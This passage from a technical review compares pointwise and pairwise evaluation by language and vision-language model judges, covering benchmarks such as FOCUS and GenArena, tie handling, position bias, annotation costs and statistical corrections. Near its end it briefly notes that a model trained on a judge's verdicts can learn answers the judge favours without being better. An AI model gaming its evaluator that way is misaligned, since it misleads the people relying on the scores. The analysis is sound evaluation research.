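with the arcsine in radians. For *r* = 0.49 this gives 66%, about 11 points below the pairwise figure. The conversion is crude, because marks from 1 to 5 don't follow a bell curve and two randomly chosen answers usually belong to different questions. People's marks may also be noisier than their pairwise verdicts, which would lower the correlation however good the judge was.

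A second result allows a more direct comparison because it measures marks and pairwise verdicts on the same scale, as the share that annotators agreed with when they reviewed them. They agreed with 69.9% of GPT-4V's marks and 79.3% of its pairwise verdicts. For Google's Gemini, the figures were 67.7% and 72.4%. But there are five possible marks and only three possible verdicts, so a mark is harder to get exactly right. The annotators also graded the judges' written analyses, and a persuasive analysis may have made them more likely to agree.

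### Answers with planted errors

Khan and colleagues tested four newer judges in April 2026 on FOCUS, a benchmark of outputs with known flaws. They collected 600 questions about images and had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer them, then write altered copies of the answers. For example, it changed strawberries on a table to raspberries, and rainbow sprinkles on cupcakes to chocolate ones. Annotators then separated the real errors from the harmless changes described in the first section. The researchers also made similar alterations to images generated from 750 prompts.

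FOCUS contains 4,089 altered outputs, 3,097 with damaging changes and 992 with harmless ones. The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5. Each used four prompts per format. Some prompts included a rubric, and some asked for separate judgments on qualities such as relevance, clarity and completeness. In the pairwise format, the judges received each pair in both orders and could also answer that both outputs were equally good or both unacceptable.

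A pointwise judge missed an error if it gave the damaged output the same mark as the original. A pairwise judge missed it if it didn't pick the original. The ranges cover all four judges and all four prompts:

| Outputs | Errors missed, pointwise | Errors missed, pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers about images | 25–48% | 12–23% |
| Generated images | 32–56% | 18–36% |

A plausible reason for the difference is that seeing both answers shows the judge where to look. A judge that sees only the answer with chocolate sprinkles has to check every detail against the photo to find the error. If it also sees the original answer, it can focus on the sprinkles, since the two answers agree about nearly everything else. Comparing answers from different models would help less, because they would differ in many places.

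Pairwise judging did better even though its simplest prompt was less suited to the task. That prompt listed the usual criteria from the previous section, plus creativity. The simplest pointwise prompt listed correctness with respect to the image first and also included invented details as something to check.

### What the miss rates measure

The FOCUS measure counts any change in a judge's mark as a detected error, even if the damaged answer gets a higher mark than the original. A judge that gave random marks from 1 to 5 would give both answers the same mark 20% of the time. By this measure it would miss 20% of the errors in text answers, fewer than any of the four judges missed in the pointwise format.

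The problem is worse when the judge gives several marks, because FOCUS then counts an error as missed only if every relevant mark stays the same. With two random marks, that happens 4% of the time. Asking GPT-5.4 for separate marks cut its miss rate from 44.1% to 28.2%, but there is little sign that it became better at spotting errors. Its marks became more changeable in general, as the share of harmless changes that left them the same also fell, from 47.8% to 28.4%.

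Randomness has the opposite effect in the pairwise format. A judge that chose at random between the two answers would miss 50% of the errors, and one that chose at random among all four replies would miss 75%. The measure therefore favors pointwise judging, and the true advantage of pairwise judging could be larger than the table shows.

However, the harmless changes raise a doubt about the pairwise results. Here is how often each judge reacted to the two kinds of change in text answers, using the simplest prompts:

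| Judge | Mark changed: damaged | Mark changed: harmless | Original preferred: damaged | Original preferred: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.7% | 56.6% | 86.9% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9% | 52.2% | 84.3% | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.4% | 56.9% | 77.2% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 59.4% | 50.0% | 85.7% | 86.0% |

In the pairwise format, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the original almost as often after a harmless change as after an error, and Claude Opus 4.6 preferred it more often after a harmless change. A judge that could recognise the unaltered text would produce similar results without looking at the image. Some of these preferences may be defensible, because a paraphrase can read slightly worse than the original without deserving a lower mark, but the judges seldom called a tie even though they had that option.

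The pointwise marks separated errors from harmless changes slightly better, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. FOCUS is therefore good evidence that comparison makes judges more sensitive to differences, but much weaker evidence that it helps them tell which differences are errors. Khan and colleagues recommend pairwise judging as the most reliable format, but these figures don't fully support that. The comparison between the formats would be fairer if only a fall in the mark counted as a detection.

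The researchers also tried pointwise marking with the original answer as a reference, and the damaged answers got full marks in 15 to 22% of cases. A random marker would give full marks 20% of the time, so these rates are not as good as their similarity to the pairwise result suggests. The reference was also unusually helpful, because the damaged answer differed from it only where the researchers had made changes. With a freshly written reference, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of giving full marks to damaged answers rose from 15.1% to 18.8%.

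### Edited images and tied marks

*GenArena*, from February 2026, tests VLMs as judges of generated images and videos. For each pair, it checks whether the judge picks the output that people preferred or, in the pointwise format, gives it the higher mark. The results on EditScore-Bench, a set of edited images, were:

| Judge | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 58.3% | 83.7% |
| GLM 4.6V Flash | 68.3% | 87.2% |
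| InternVL3.5 8B | 53.4% | 75.0% |
| UnifiedReward, a version of Qwen3-VL 8B trained as a judge | 75.0% | 73.3% |

Part of the gain comes from how *GenArena* treats ties. It counted all the pairs in which Qwen3-VL's marks were tied, 23.5% of the total, as errors. In the pairwise format the judge had to pick a winner, so even a blind guess would be right half the time. Counting half the ties as correct raises the pointwise score to 58.3 + 23.5/2 = 70% and cuts the gain from 25 points to about 14, which is still large.

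Pairwise judging did not help the trained judge on this benchmark. Training had raised its pointwise accuracy by almost 17 points but lowered its pairwise accuracy by more than 10. On the study's four other benchmarks, pairwise judging improved the same judge's accuracy by 1.0 to 9.5 points. The best format can therefore depend on how a judge was trained, and results for an ordinary VLM may not apply to a specialised one.

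Pairwise verdicts were also more stable. *GenArena* ran Qwen3-VL five times on the same pairs and measured agreement between the runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows more than two raters. On EditScore-Bench, alpha was 0.58 for verdicts based on marks and 0.71 for direct comparisons. Verdicts based on marks change easily when the marks are close, because raising one mark from 7 to 8 can turn a tie into a win.

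A more striking result concerns rankings of models. For seven image-editing models, the ranking from pairwise verdicts had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the ranking from LMArena's users. The ranking from pointwise marks had a correlation of 0.36. But several things besides the format differed:

- GPT-4.1 gave the pointwise marks, while Qwen3-VL 8B made the comparisons.
- The pointwise marks came from several different papers.
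- LMArena's ranking is itself based on pairwise votes, which may give pairwise judging an advantage.

With only seven models, one unusual score can also change the correlation a lot. Google's Nano Banana ranked first on LMArena but fourth by pointwise score, with 7.10 against the leader's 7.56. If it had ranked first on both, the correlation would have been 0.61 instead of 0.36.

### Forced choice or ties

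*GenArena* doesn't let its judge call a tie. Before settling on this rule, the researchers tested a tie option on GenAI-Bench, where people could also vote for a tie:

| People's verdict | Judge picks A | Judge picks B | Judge calls a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 55.8% | 6.2% | 37.9% |
| B is better | 6.8% | 54.0% | 39.2% |
| Tie | 17.8% | 16.8% | 65.4% |

On pairs where people had a preference, the judge agreed with them 54.9% of the time when it could call a tie and 83.9% when it had to choose a winner. *GenArena* attributes the ties to "laziness bias", the judge's tendency to call a tie to avoid difficult reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the judge needs a larger difference than people do to pick a winner.

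Either way, the judge could tell more about these pairs than its ties suggested. It called a tie in about 38.5% of them, and forcing it to choose raised its accuracy by 29 percentage points. If its other verdicts stayed the same, it was right on about 75% of the pairs it had called ties (29/38.5).

A forced choice does worse on outputs that are equally good, because the judge has to invent a winner. When ties were allowed, the judge recognised 65.4% of them. *GenArena* recovers some ties by counting conflicting verdicts as ties, the usual remedy for position bias. Like other errors, invented preferences distort a ranking mainly when they favour particular models, for example if the judge always picks the brighter of two equally good images.

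Judges also differ in how often they call ties. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4V called ties about as often as people did, while Gemini, LLaVA and CogVLM tended strongly to name a winner. Before allowing ties, an evaluator can compare the judge's tie rate with people's on a sample of pairs.

### Text answers with a misleading tone

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence against pairwise judging. The researchers tested four open judge models on text alone. The judges assessed only whether an answer followed formatting instructions, such as to write exactly three paragraphs and include certain keywords. A program could check this, so the researchers knew which answers were correct.

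Researchers took answers that followed every instruction and rewrote them in a more confident, wordier or more flattering tone, so both versions deserved the same verdict. When judges scored each answer separately, they gave both versions the same mark in 85 to 93% of cases. In direct comparisons, they called a tie in only 2 to 7% of cases and often preferred the rewritten version.

The researchers say they calculated probability-weighted marks. These would almost never be exactly equal, so the researchers presumably rounded them before counting ties. Rounding would hide small effects of tone. For example, a confident rewrite might raise a mark from 5.8 to 6.1, but both round to 6.

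They also gave the judges pairs from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with answers from six models. They recorded which answer each judge preferred, rewrote the losing answer in one of the three tones, and asked again. The preference switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when judges compared the two answers directly, but in only 9% when the preference was inferred from the score each answer received.

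As Tripathi and colleagues point out, this test doesn't measure accuracy. It started from the judge's own verdict, which may have been wrong. A plain paraphrase of the losing answer would have been a useful control, because some verdicts might switch after any rewording.

Another of their tests does measure accuracy, by pairing an answer that followed all three instructions with one that broke one, two or three. Both formats usually identified the better answer. When the researchers gave the worse answer a confident tone, pairwise accuracy fell sharply for answers that broke one or two instructions, while pointwise accuracy hardly changed. This is stronger evidence than the switched preferences because the verdicts caused by the confident tone were certainly wrong.

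The effect can also change a ranking. When the researchers rewrote the answers of the three lowest-ranked models in a confident tone, those models rose considerably in the pairwise ranking but much less in the pointwise one.

### Ordinary pairs and trick pairs

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested text-only judges on two kinds of pair. The ordinary pairs came from MT-Bench. The trick pairs came from LLMBar, where one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. The table shows how often the judges agreed with people:

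| Judge | Ordinary pairs, pointwise | Ordinary pairs, pairwise | Trick pairs, pointwise | Trick pairs, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

All four judges did better on ordinary pairs when they compared the two answers, and better on trick pairs when they scored each answer separately. The advantage of separate scoring on trick pairs shrinks as the judges get stronger. It is 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo but less than 2 for GPT-4o, which is only six of the 319 trick pairs and could be chance. All these judges are old, so the advantage may be smaller still for current models.

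Ties account for some of the pairwise advantage on ordinary pairs, because the judges gave whole-number scores there and often gave two answers the same score. Jeong and colleagues therefore tested 358 ordinary pairs without human ties, using probability-weighted scores. Pairwise judging still did better, but its advantage with GPT-4o as the judge was only 3.6 points, compared with 17 points on the MT-Bench pairs. The two sets of pairs differ in other ways, so ties may not explain the whole change.

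The researchers read the judge's explanations for 100 wrong pairwise verdicts on trick pairs. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the weaknesses of the answer it then chose. One task was to write a witty headline summarising an article about a study that linked spinach to intelligence. The judge noted that "Spinach It To Win" might be exaggerated and too informal, but still chose it.

Their remedy, PRePair, combines the two formats. It works in three steps:

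1. The judge analyses the first answer without seeing the second.
2. It analyses the second answer without seeing the first.
3. It receives both answers with both analyses and picks the better one.

One instruction was to give an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The first answer listed many applications, and the second described a robot vacuum cleaner. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared them directly, it chose the first for its breadth. When it analysed the first answer alone, it identified the requirement for a single example and then chose the second.

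PRePair raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on trick pairs from 36.1% to 54.2% and GPT-4o mini's from 68.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4o gained only 0.3 points. On ordinary pairs, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 lost about 3 points, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o hardly changed.

The improvement seems to come from analyzing each answer separately. In a control test where the judge wrote analyses in the same format but could see both answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 37.6%. Simply asking for reasons before the verdict was no better and lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 85.9% to 83.1%. Khan and colleagues likewise found that letting VLM judges reason for longer generally made their comparisons worse.

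### A test that was harder for pairwise judges

*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that VLMs trained as judges did better on average with pointwise than with pairwise judging, which seems to contradict the other image studies. Training LLaVA-OneVision 7B as a judge raised its accuracy on the benchmark by 14.7 points.

The way the researchers chose the pairs may explain this. For about three quarters of the benchmark, they had four small VLMs compare the two answers and kept only the pairs that all four got wrong. Annotators then removed pairs with incorrect or ambiguous labels. The benchmark therefore consists largely of pairs that small models get wrong when they compare answers. The researchers applied no similar filter to remove pairs that these models get right when they score each answer separately.

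One of the four small VLMs was another version of LLaVA-OneVision 7B. Before its training as a judge, LLaVA-OneVision 7B was right on only 29.6% of the pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A trained version may still share some of the weaknesses that the filter selected for. The result shows that pointwise judging can win on pairs that mislead a pairwise judge, which fits the findings on trick pairs, but it is weak evidence about which format would win on an ordinary sample of answers about images.

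### Marking two answers side by side

Most of the studies above change both whether the judge sees a rival answer and whether it has to name a winner. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) changed only the first. Text-only judges marked answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as fluency and tone in 47 language varieties. They saw either a single answer or two answers to the same prompt, and when they saw two, they marked both. The researchers call the two-answer condition "pairwise", although the judge never named a winner.

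The researchers then worked out from the marks which answer the judge preferred, or whether it had given a tie, and compared this with people's marks:

| Judge | One answer | One answer, with three marked examples | Two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 41.7% | 44.0% | 59.2% |
| o3 | 45.1% | 44.7% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.5% | 39.4% | 57.1% |

Showing the judge a second, unmarked answer helped far more than showing it three marked examples. It also made the judge's marks more accurate. GPT-4.1's score rose from 32.2 to 38.5 out of 100 on a measure of exact matches that gives each of the five marks equal weight.

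A second answer seems to serve some of the same purpose as a rubric by giving the judge something to compare an answer against. Adding a detailed rubric raised the average on that measure by 4.3 points when the judge evaluated one answer, but by only about 1 point when it evaluated two together.

The comparison favors the judge that sees two answers in one way, because the human annotators also saw both answers before scoring them. If a weak rival led annotators to give an answer a 5 instead of a 4, a judge that saw the answer alone could not anticipate this. Scores from people who saw each answer alone would show how much of the gain depends on this advantage.

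### Why the formats disagree

Pairwise judging magnifies small differences between two answers, whether or not those differences matter. Suppose a judge would rate two captions 3.9 and 4.1 on a five-point scale but can only give whole numbers. If it scores them separately, both get a 4. If it compares them, it picks the second. That choice is right if the second caption rates higher because it mentions a bakery in the image that the first leaves out, which the equal scores fail to show. But if it rates higher only because it sounds more confident, the captions should have tied.

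Much of the conflict between the studies arises because their judges had different kinds of changes to detect. In FOCUS, the altered answer and the original were nearly identical, so anything that drew attention to the alteration helped the judge. The pairwise judges noticed harmless alterations just as readily. In the study by Tripathi and colleagues, the answers had equal merit and differed only in tone, so greater sensitivity to differences could only make the judgments worse.

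Rounding can't be the whole explanation. Jeong and colleagues scored their trick pairs with probability-weighted marks, which can register small differences, and marking still did better than comparing. The judge must also have weighted the same features differently when marking and when comparing. Seeing two answers lets it measure them against each other as well as against the instruction, and a list of many applications looks richer than a single example, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, even if the instruction asked for only one.

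Pointwise judging doesn't remove such biases either. Chen and colleagues had a language model lengthen answers without changing their meaning, and the average mark rose by 0.6 points with GPT-4V as the judge and by 0.75 with Gemini, enough to change many verdicts. Pointwise judging was more resistant in the two text studies, but its resistance depends on the judge and the misleading feature.

The better format therefore depends on how often the two answers form a trick pair. If pairwise judging leads by *a* points on ordinary pairs and pointwise judging leads by *b* points on trick pairs, pointwise judging is more accurate overall once the share of trick pairs exceeds

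*a* / (*a* + *b*)

With the probability-weighted marks from Jeong and colleagues, GPT-4o mini has *a* = 4.2 and *b* = 10.0, which gives a threshold of about 30%. GPT-4o has *a* = 3.6 and *b* = 1.9, which gives about 66%. These thresholds are rough because the leads are based on a few hundred pairs, and they apply to text-only judging by old models.

The share of trick pairs also varies. It may be small when a judge compares two models that were never trained on its verdicts. A model trained on those verdicts can learn to write answers that the judge favors but that are no better, which makes trick pairs more common.

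## What each format costs and how the cost is cut

With many models, pairwise evaluation needs far more judgements than pointwise evaluation. Suppose *n* models each answer *N* prompts. Marking every answer once takes *nN* judgements. Comparing every pair of models on every prompt, in both orders to control position bias, takes *n*(*n* − 1)*N*, which is *n* − 1 times as many. Here are the totals for 14 models and 1,948 prompts:

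| Design | Judgements for 14 models | Judgements to add one more |
|---|---|---|
| Mark every answer | 27,272 | 1,948 |
| Compare with one baseline, both orders | 54,544 | 3,896 |
| Compare with three baselines, both orders | 163,632 | 11,688 |
| Compare every pair, both orders | 354,536 | 54,544 |

The last row is an upper limit, because a Bradley–Terry rating can compare models that were never judged against each other. The first row may be too low if the judge model changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), a study of text-only judges, warns that such a change is likely to shift marks more than pairwise results. If a company retires the judge, the evaluator may have to mark all 15 models' answers again, which takes 29,220 judgements instead of the 1,948 needed for one model.

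### Hours of voting

CapArena's 6,522 votes took 142 seconds each on average, or about 257 hours in total. At the $18 an hour that Bitton, Bansal and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers for *VisIT-Bench*, that would cost about $4,600. Each of the 15 competitors, including the human descriptions, appeared in about 870 votes. Collecting as many votes for another model would take about 34 hours.

Hurrying annotators is risky. Cheng and colleagues discarded votes cast in under five seconds and checked the work of annotators who were consistently faster than average.

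It can also be hard to get the same voters back. In *EuroExec* (2026), experts judged text answers to business decision tasks. The paper warns that an organisation can't feasibly add newer models once its experts are no longer available, because a new panel would produce different numbers.

### The work behind an answer key

Marking answers against a key costs little because a program does it, but people first have to write and check the questions. Rädsch, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging vision language model (VLM) evaluation gaps*, note that MMMU relied on 50 college students and that MME-RealWorld, another large benchmark, needed 25 annotators and seven experts.

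Rädsch and colleagues cut this labour by generating 37,171 questions from 1,704 images in which the objects already had outlines. For example, a program can count the cars in a photo by counting their outlines. People added only what the program couldn't work out, such as whether something hides part of an object. This cost about $27 per dataset on average, not counting the original outlines or the 162,946 human answers the researchers collected to measure how hard and ambiguous the questions were.

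They also reduced the number of those answers by asking up to six people each question and stopping once four agreed. This took 4.4 answers per question on average, 27% fewer than asking all six. Stopping early doesn't change the majority answer, because the remaining people couldn't outvote four. It does hide some disagreement, because a question looks unanimous if the first four people agree, even if the other two would have disagreed.

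An answer key saves human work when a team tests many models. Suppose the team spends 15 minutes on each of 1,000 questions, or 250 hours in total, about as long as CapArena's voting took. It can then score any number of models without more human work, while each new model in CapArena would need 34 hours of voting. But once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, the team has to write harder ones. References and rubrics also take time to write, and a rubric that every model satisfies has to be replaced too. Voting doesn't have this problem, because people can still compare two excellent answers.

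### How many votes separate two models

If a model's true win rate is *p*, the number of votes needed for a 95% margin of error of *m* is about

votes = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

To separate a model from its rival, the margin has to be no larger than the model's lead over 50%:

| Win rate | Gap in Elo points | Margin needed | Decisive votes | Hours at 142 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 10 points | 92 | 4 |
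| 55% | 35 | 5 points | 380 | 15 |
| 52% | 14 | 2 points | 2,397 | 95 |
| 51% | 7 | 1 point | 9,600 | 379 |

Halving the lead roughly quadruples the votes needed to detect it. Even these vote counts are too low to detect a lead reliably. With 2,400 votes, a model whose true win rate is 52% will score below 52% about half the time, and its confidence interval will then include 50%. Detecting the lead 80% of the time takes about 4,900 votes.

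Ties further raise the number of votes needed. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of ties on Arena at roughly 27.5%. At that rate, collecting 2,400 decisive votes takes about 3,300 votes in total.

Forbidding ties doesn't necessarily help. If people who would have called a tie pick a winner at random, the 52% win rate falls to 51.45%, and separating the models takes about 4,600 votes. A forced choice also hides how many voters saw no difference, as Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge*. A split of 60 to 40 could mean that everyone had a preference, or that 90% saw no difference and the rest split 6 to 4.

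Disagreement between voters has a similar effect. If it lowers a 60% win rate to 54%, as random judging errors did in the section on captions, it takes about 600 votes instead of 92 to show that the model is ahead. It is usually better to collect these votes on new prompts than to add voters per prompt. One vote on each of five photos gives more information about the models than five votes on one photo, which show which answer people prefer for that photo.

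When Sargent and colleagues looked at Arena's leaderboard for text-only maths questions in October 2026, it had so few votes that the top model's true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 29.

### What a judge model costs

CapArena's automatic version compares a new model with three baselines on 600 images. These 1,800 comparisons cost $4 in 2025, or about 0.2 cents each. People working at the pace of CapArena's annotators would have needed 71 hours. *JudgeLM* (2023) reported spending about $4,000 on 100,000 GPT-4 judgements of text answers, or 4 cents each.

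A current estimate can use the prices that Sargent and colleagues took from four models on Chatbot Arena in September 2026: $40, $3, $0.16 and $0.07 per million tokens. The judge's software also turns each image into tokens, and the number depends on the model and the image's resolution. Suppose a judge uses 1,000 tokens for the image, 300 for the instructions, 150 for a reference, 200 for each caption and 150 for its reply. Marking one caption then takes 1,800 tokens, and comparing two takes 2,000.

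| Price per million tokens | 1,800 comparisons | 27,272 marks | 354,536 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $144 | $1,964 | $28,363 |
| $3 | $10.80 | $147 | $2,127 |
| $0.16 | $0.58 | $7.85 | $113 |
| $0.07 | $0.25 | $3.44 | $50 |

These figures are rough because companies usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. A judge that writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before its verdict would also roughly double the bill.

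A pairwise comparison costs only 11% more than a pointwise score, because the image takes up half the tokens and the judge needs it only once for two captions. A smaller image would be cheaper, but it might lose details such as whether a cyclist wears a helmet.

The choice of judge affects cost more than the choice of format does. All 354,536 comparisons by the $0.16 judge cost far less than 27,272 marks by the $40 judge. But a cheap judge may be less accurate, and good ones can be too expensive for researchers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of text-only judges, stopped using Claude Sonnet 5 because of its cost.

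Open models have no fee per call, but the hardware to run them costs money. *GenArena*, the study of generated images, used the open model Qwen3-VL 32B to rank 14 image-editing models on 6,086 prompts. The correlation with LMArena's ranking was 0.87 for basic edits, 0.80 for edits that require reasoning, and 0.50 for edits that combine several images. All three correlations use the same LMArena ranking, so the 0.50 may partly reflect a difference in tasks.

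Showing each pair in only one order halves the number of judge calls, but the result mixes the judge's preference with its position bias. Zhang and colleagues show this in *BayesJudge* with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the judge picks answer A. Suppose the log-odds are 0.8 when A comes first and 0.2 when it comes second. The average, 0.5, measures the preference for A, and half the difference, 0.3, measures the position bias, but neither can be calculated from the 0.8 alone.

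Fang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that judging each pair of responses in both orders instead of one raised GPT-4o's consistency with human preferences from 88.9% to 92.1%, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's from 78.7% to 86.7%, on *Creation-MMBench*, a benchmark of creative tasks based on images. A compromise is to show each pair once, with the two responses in random order. Neither model then benefits from its position on average, but single verdicts remain unreliable.

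### Comparing with a few baselines

With fixed baselines, adding a model takes the same number of comparisons no matter how many models are already on the list, but the results are less precise when two of the new models are close in quality.

Suppose models X and Y differ by 14 Elo points. About 2,400 direct comparisons give the margin in the table above. If each model is compared only with a baseline of the same strength, the errors in both results add up, and the same precision takes 4,800 comparisons per model, or 9,600 in total. If both models beat the baseline 90% of the time, the total rises to about 26,700, because most of the verdicts are predictable wins. These figures assume the Bradley–Terry formula holds.

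But the same comparisons with the baseline can be reused to measure a model's gap to every other model. Measuring every gap among 14 models this precisely takes 67,200 comparisons with an equally strong baseline, versus 218,400 if each pair is compared directly. A baseline therefore saves comparisons on a long leaderboard but wastes them when a developer only wants to know whether a new version beats the last one.

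### Choosing which pairs to compare

Another way to save votes is to choose pairs for which one more vote would reduce uncertainty the most. CapArena used a rule from *Chatbot Arena* (2024). If a pair has *k* votes so far, and the variance of those votes is *s*², the chance of showing the pair next is proportional to

√(*s*² / *k*) − √(*s*² / (*k* + 1))

The first term is the standard error now, and the second is the standard error after one more vote. For a win rate *p* without ties, *s*² is *p*(1 − *p*):

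| Votes so far | Win rate | Drop in standard error | Relative chance of being shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.0074 | 30 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.0044 | 18 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.00025 | 1 |

The rule mainly favours pairs with few votes. It focuses only weakly on models of similar strength, though Cheng and colleagues describe it as a way to do that. In a simulation by Sargent and colleagues, it spread the votes almost evenly.

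They also tested a rule for choosing which pairs to compare when the goal is to find the best of ten text models. In 90% of rounds, the rule chose a pair with at least one model that could still be the best, and otherwise it chose a pair at random. They simulated the votes with a reward model trained to predict people's preferences. After 10,000 votes, they could confidently identify the best model in 52% of trials, compared with 38% when every pair was equally likely to be chosen.

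Collecting more votes on the top models leaves less information about weaker ones. It also requires a correction like Arena's, which gives less weight to votes on models that appear often. In this case, the evaluator divides each vote's weight by the chance that its pair would be shown, so a vote on a pair with a 2% chance counts five times as much as one on a pair with a 10% chance. In a simulation that favoured the top five models, Sargent and colleagues calculated intervals meant to contain the true gap between two models 90% of the time. For the pair with the worst results, the intervals contained the true gap in only 40% of trials without the weights and in 88% with them.

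### Correcting a judge with a few human votes

An evaluator can collect thousands of cheap verdicts from a judge model and use a small number of human votes to correct them. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, use this estimate:

estimate = λ × (judge's average on a large set) + average of (human verdict − λ × judge's verdict) on a small set

The weight λ lies between 0, which ignores the judge, and 1. The method works for both marks and pairwise verdicts.

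Suppose a judge picks model X in 64% of 10,000 comparisons. In another 400 comparisons, people pick X 55% of the time and the judge picks it 62% of the time. The judge seems to overrate X by 7 points, so with λ = 1 the estimated rate at which people prefer X is 64 + (55 − 62) = 57%.

Rearranging the formula shows what the judge contributes:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the small set)

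Here that is 55 + (64 − 62) = 57. The judge favored X slightly more on the large set, which suggests that the 400 comparisons were unusually hard for X, so the correction raises the estimate.

The gain in precision can be modest. An estimate from the 400 human votes alone has a standard error of 2.5 points. If the judge disagrees with people on 21% of pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.3 points with λ = 1, and 2.05 with the best λ, about 0.57. With the best λ, the estimate is as precise as one from about 590 human votes, so 10,000 verdicts from the judge save about 190 votes, or seven and a half hours of voting at CapArena's pace.

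More verdicts from the judge would hardly help. If their correlation with human votes is *r*, even unlimited verdicts make each human vote worth at most 1 / (1 − *r*²) votes. That is 1.3 votes for a correlation of 0.5, 2.0 for 0.7 and 5.3 for 0.9. Boyeau and colleagues estimated the accuracy of five conventional image classifiers on ImageNet, using each classifier's own confidence in place of a judge, and found a gain of about 50%.

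**Correcting a pass rate.** *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses an older formula for pass-or-fail marks:

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Here *q*₁ is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and *q*₀ is the share of bad answers that it fails. If a judge passes 60% of captions, with *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.7, the true share of good captions is 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%.

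This formula amplifies errors when the judge is weak. When *q*₀ and *q*₁ are both 0.6, the denominator is 0.2, which multiplies any error in the judge's pass rate by five. In simulations with these values, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that the formula's intervals were about ten times as wide as those from the first method with a well-chosen λ. Choosing λ well also typically made the first method's intervals 35 to 55% narrower than fixing it at 1.

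Either correction can fail if the human labels don't represent the full set. For example, 400 votes on street photos wouldn't reveal a bias that affects only charts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that corrected estimates can be unstable when the labelled set is small.

One way to reduce human labeling is to send people only the cases where the judge is unsure, but this depends on the judge's confidence reflecting its accuracy. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) tried a version of this on text answers from Chatbot Arena, measuring confidence by asking the judge ten times and averaging its verdicts. That confidence was a poor guide to how often the judge was right, so the method helped with few human labels but became less effective with more.

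**Combining both savings.** Sargent and colleagues added the correction to their rule for finding the best model, which raised the share of trials in which the evaluator could identify that model from 52% to 74%. They also used the judge to reduce how often an arena runs expensive models. In a simulation with the four token prices above, this cut the arena's cost by 53% at about the same precision when the judge was perfect. The saving was 14% with a mediocre judge and 0.2% with a useless one.

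Even a good judge can't replace all human votes. Sargent and colleagues prove that if people's preferences are noisy and the chance of showing them a pair of models approaches zero, that pair's win rate can't be estimated with the usual precision. Without votes on a pair, nobody can check whether the judge is biased there. In every trial of their simulation with ten text models, the judge-only interval for at least one pair missed the true gap.

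An arena can also use votes on earlier models to give a new model a rating before many people have voted on it. It estimates how wrong a judge model is likely to be about the new model from the judge's errors on the earlier ones. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) does this with 280,737 Arena comparisons that have both a human vote and a model's verdict. They cover 74 models, with a median of 7,918 comparisons per model. The method assumes that the judge's errors on the new model will resemble those on the earlier ones, which may not hold if the new model's developer trained it to score well with judge models.

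### Using both formats

Creation-MMBench uses both pointwise and pairwise evaluation on 765 cases in 51 kinds of task, such as writing a story about a painting or planning a lesson. GPT-4o marks each answer from 1 to 10 for factual consistency with the image. It then compares the answer with one it wrote itself, once in each order, and chooses one of five verdicts from much better to much worse. Evaluating a new model therefore takes 765 marks and 1,530 comparisons.

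Pairwise and pointwise evaluation can rank the same models differently. Gemini 2.0 Pro was slightly ahead of GPT-4o in the pairwise comparisons, with a reward of 4.5 on a scale from −100 to 100. But its average pointwise mark for factual consistency was lower, at 8.53 compared with GPT-4o's 8.72, which the pairwise result alone would not have shown.

The design has two drawbacks. Volunteers had to write separate criteria for every case, and other volunteers and experts checked them. GPT-4o is also both the judge and the baseline, so any bias toward its own answers lowers every rival's reward. Such a bias would affect whether rivals beat GPT-4o more than how they rank against each other.

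VisIT-Bench adds a reference answer to pairwise comparison. For each of its 592 cases, a crowdworker wrote a caption with the details someone would need to follow the instruction without seeing the image. If the question was whether a wheelchair user could enter a shop, the caption mentioned ramps and obstacles. GPT-4 wrote an answer from the caption, and people discarded the case if the answer was wrong. Automatic captions would have been cheaper, but in a test on 150 cases they led to correct answers only 31% of the time, compared with 91% for the human captions.

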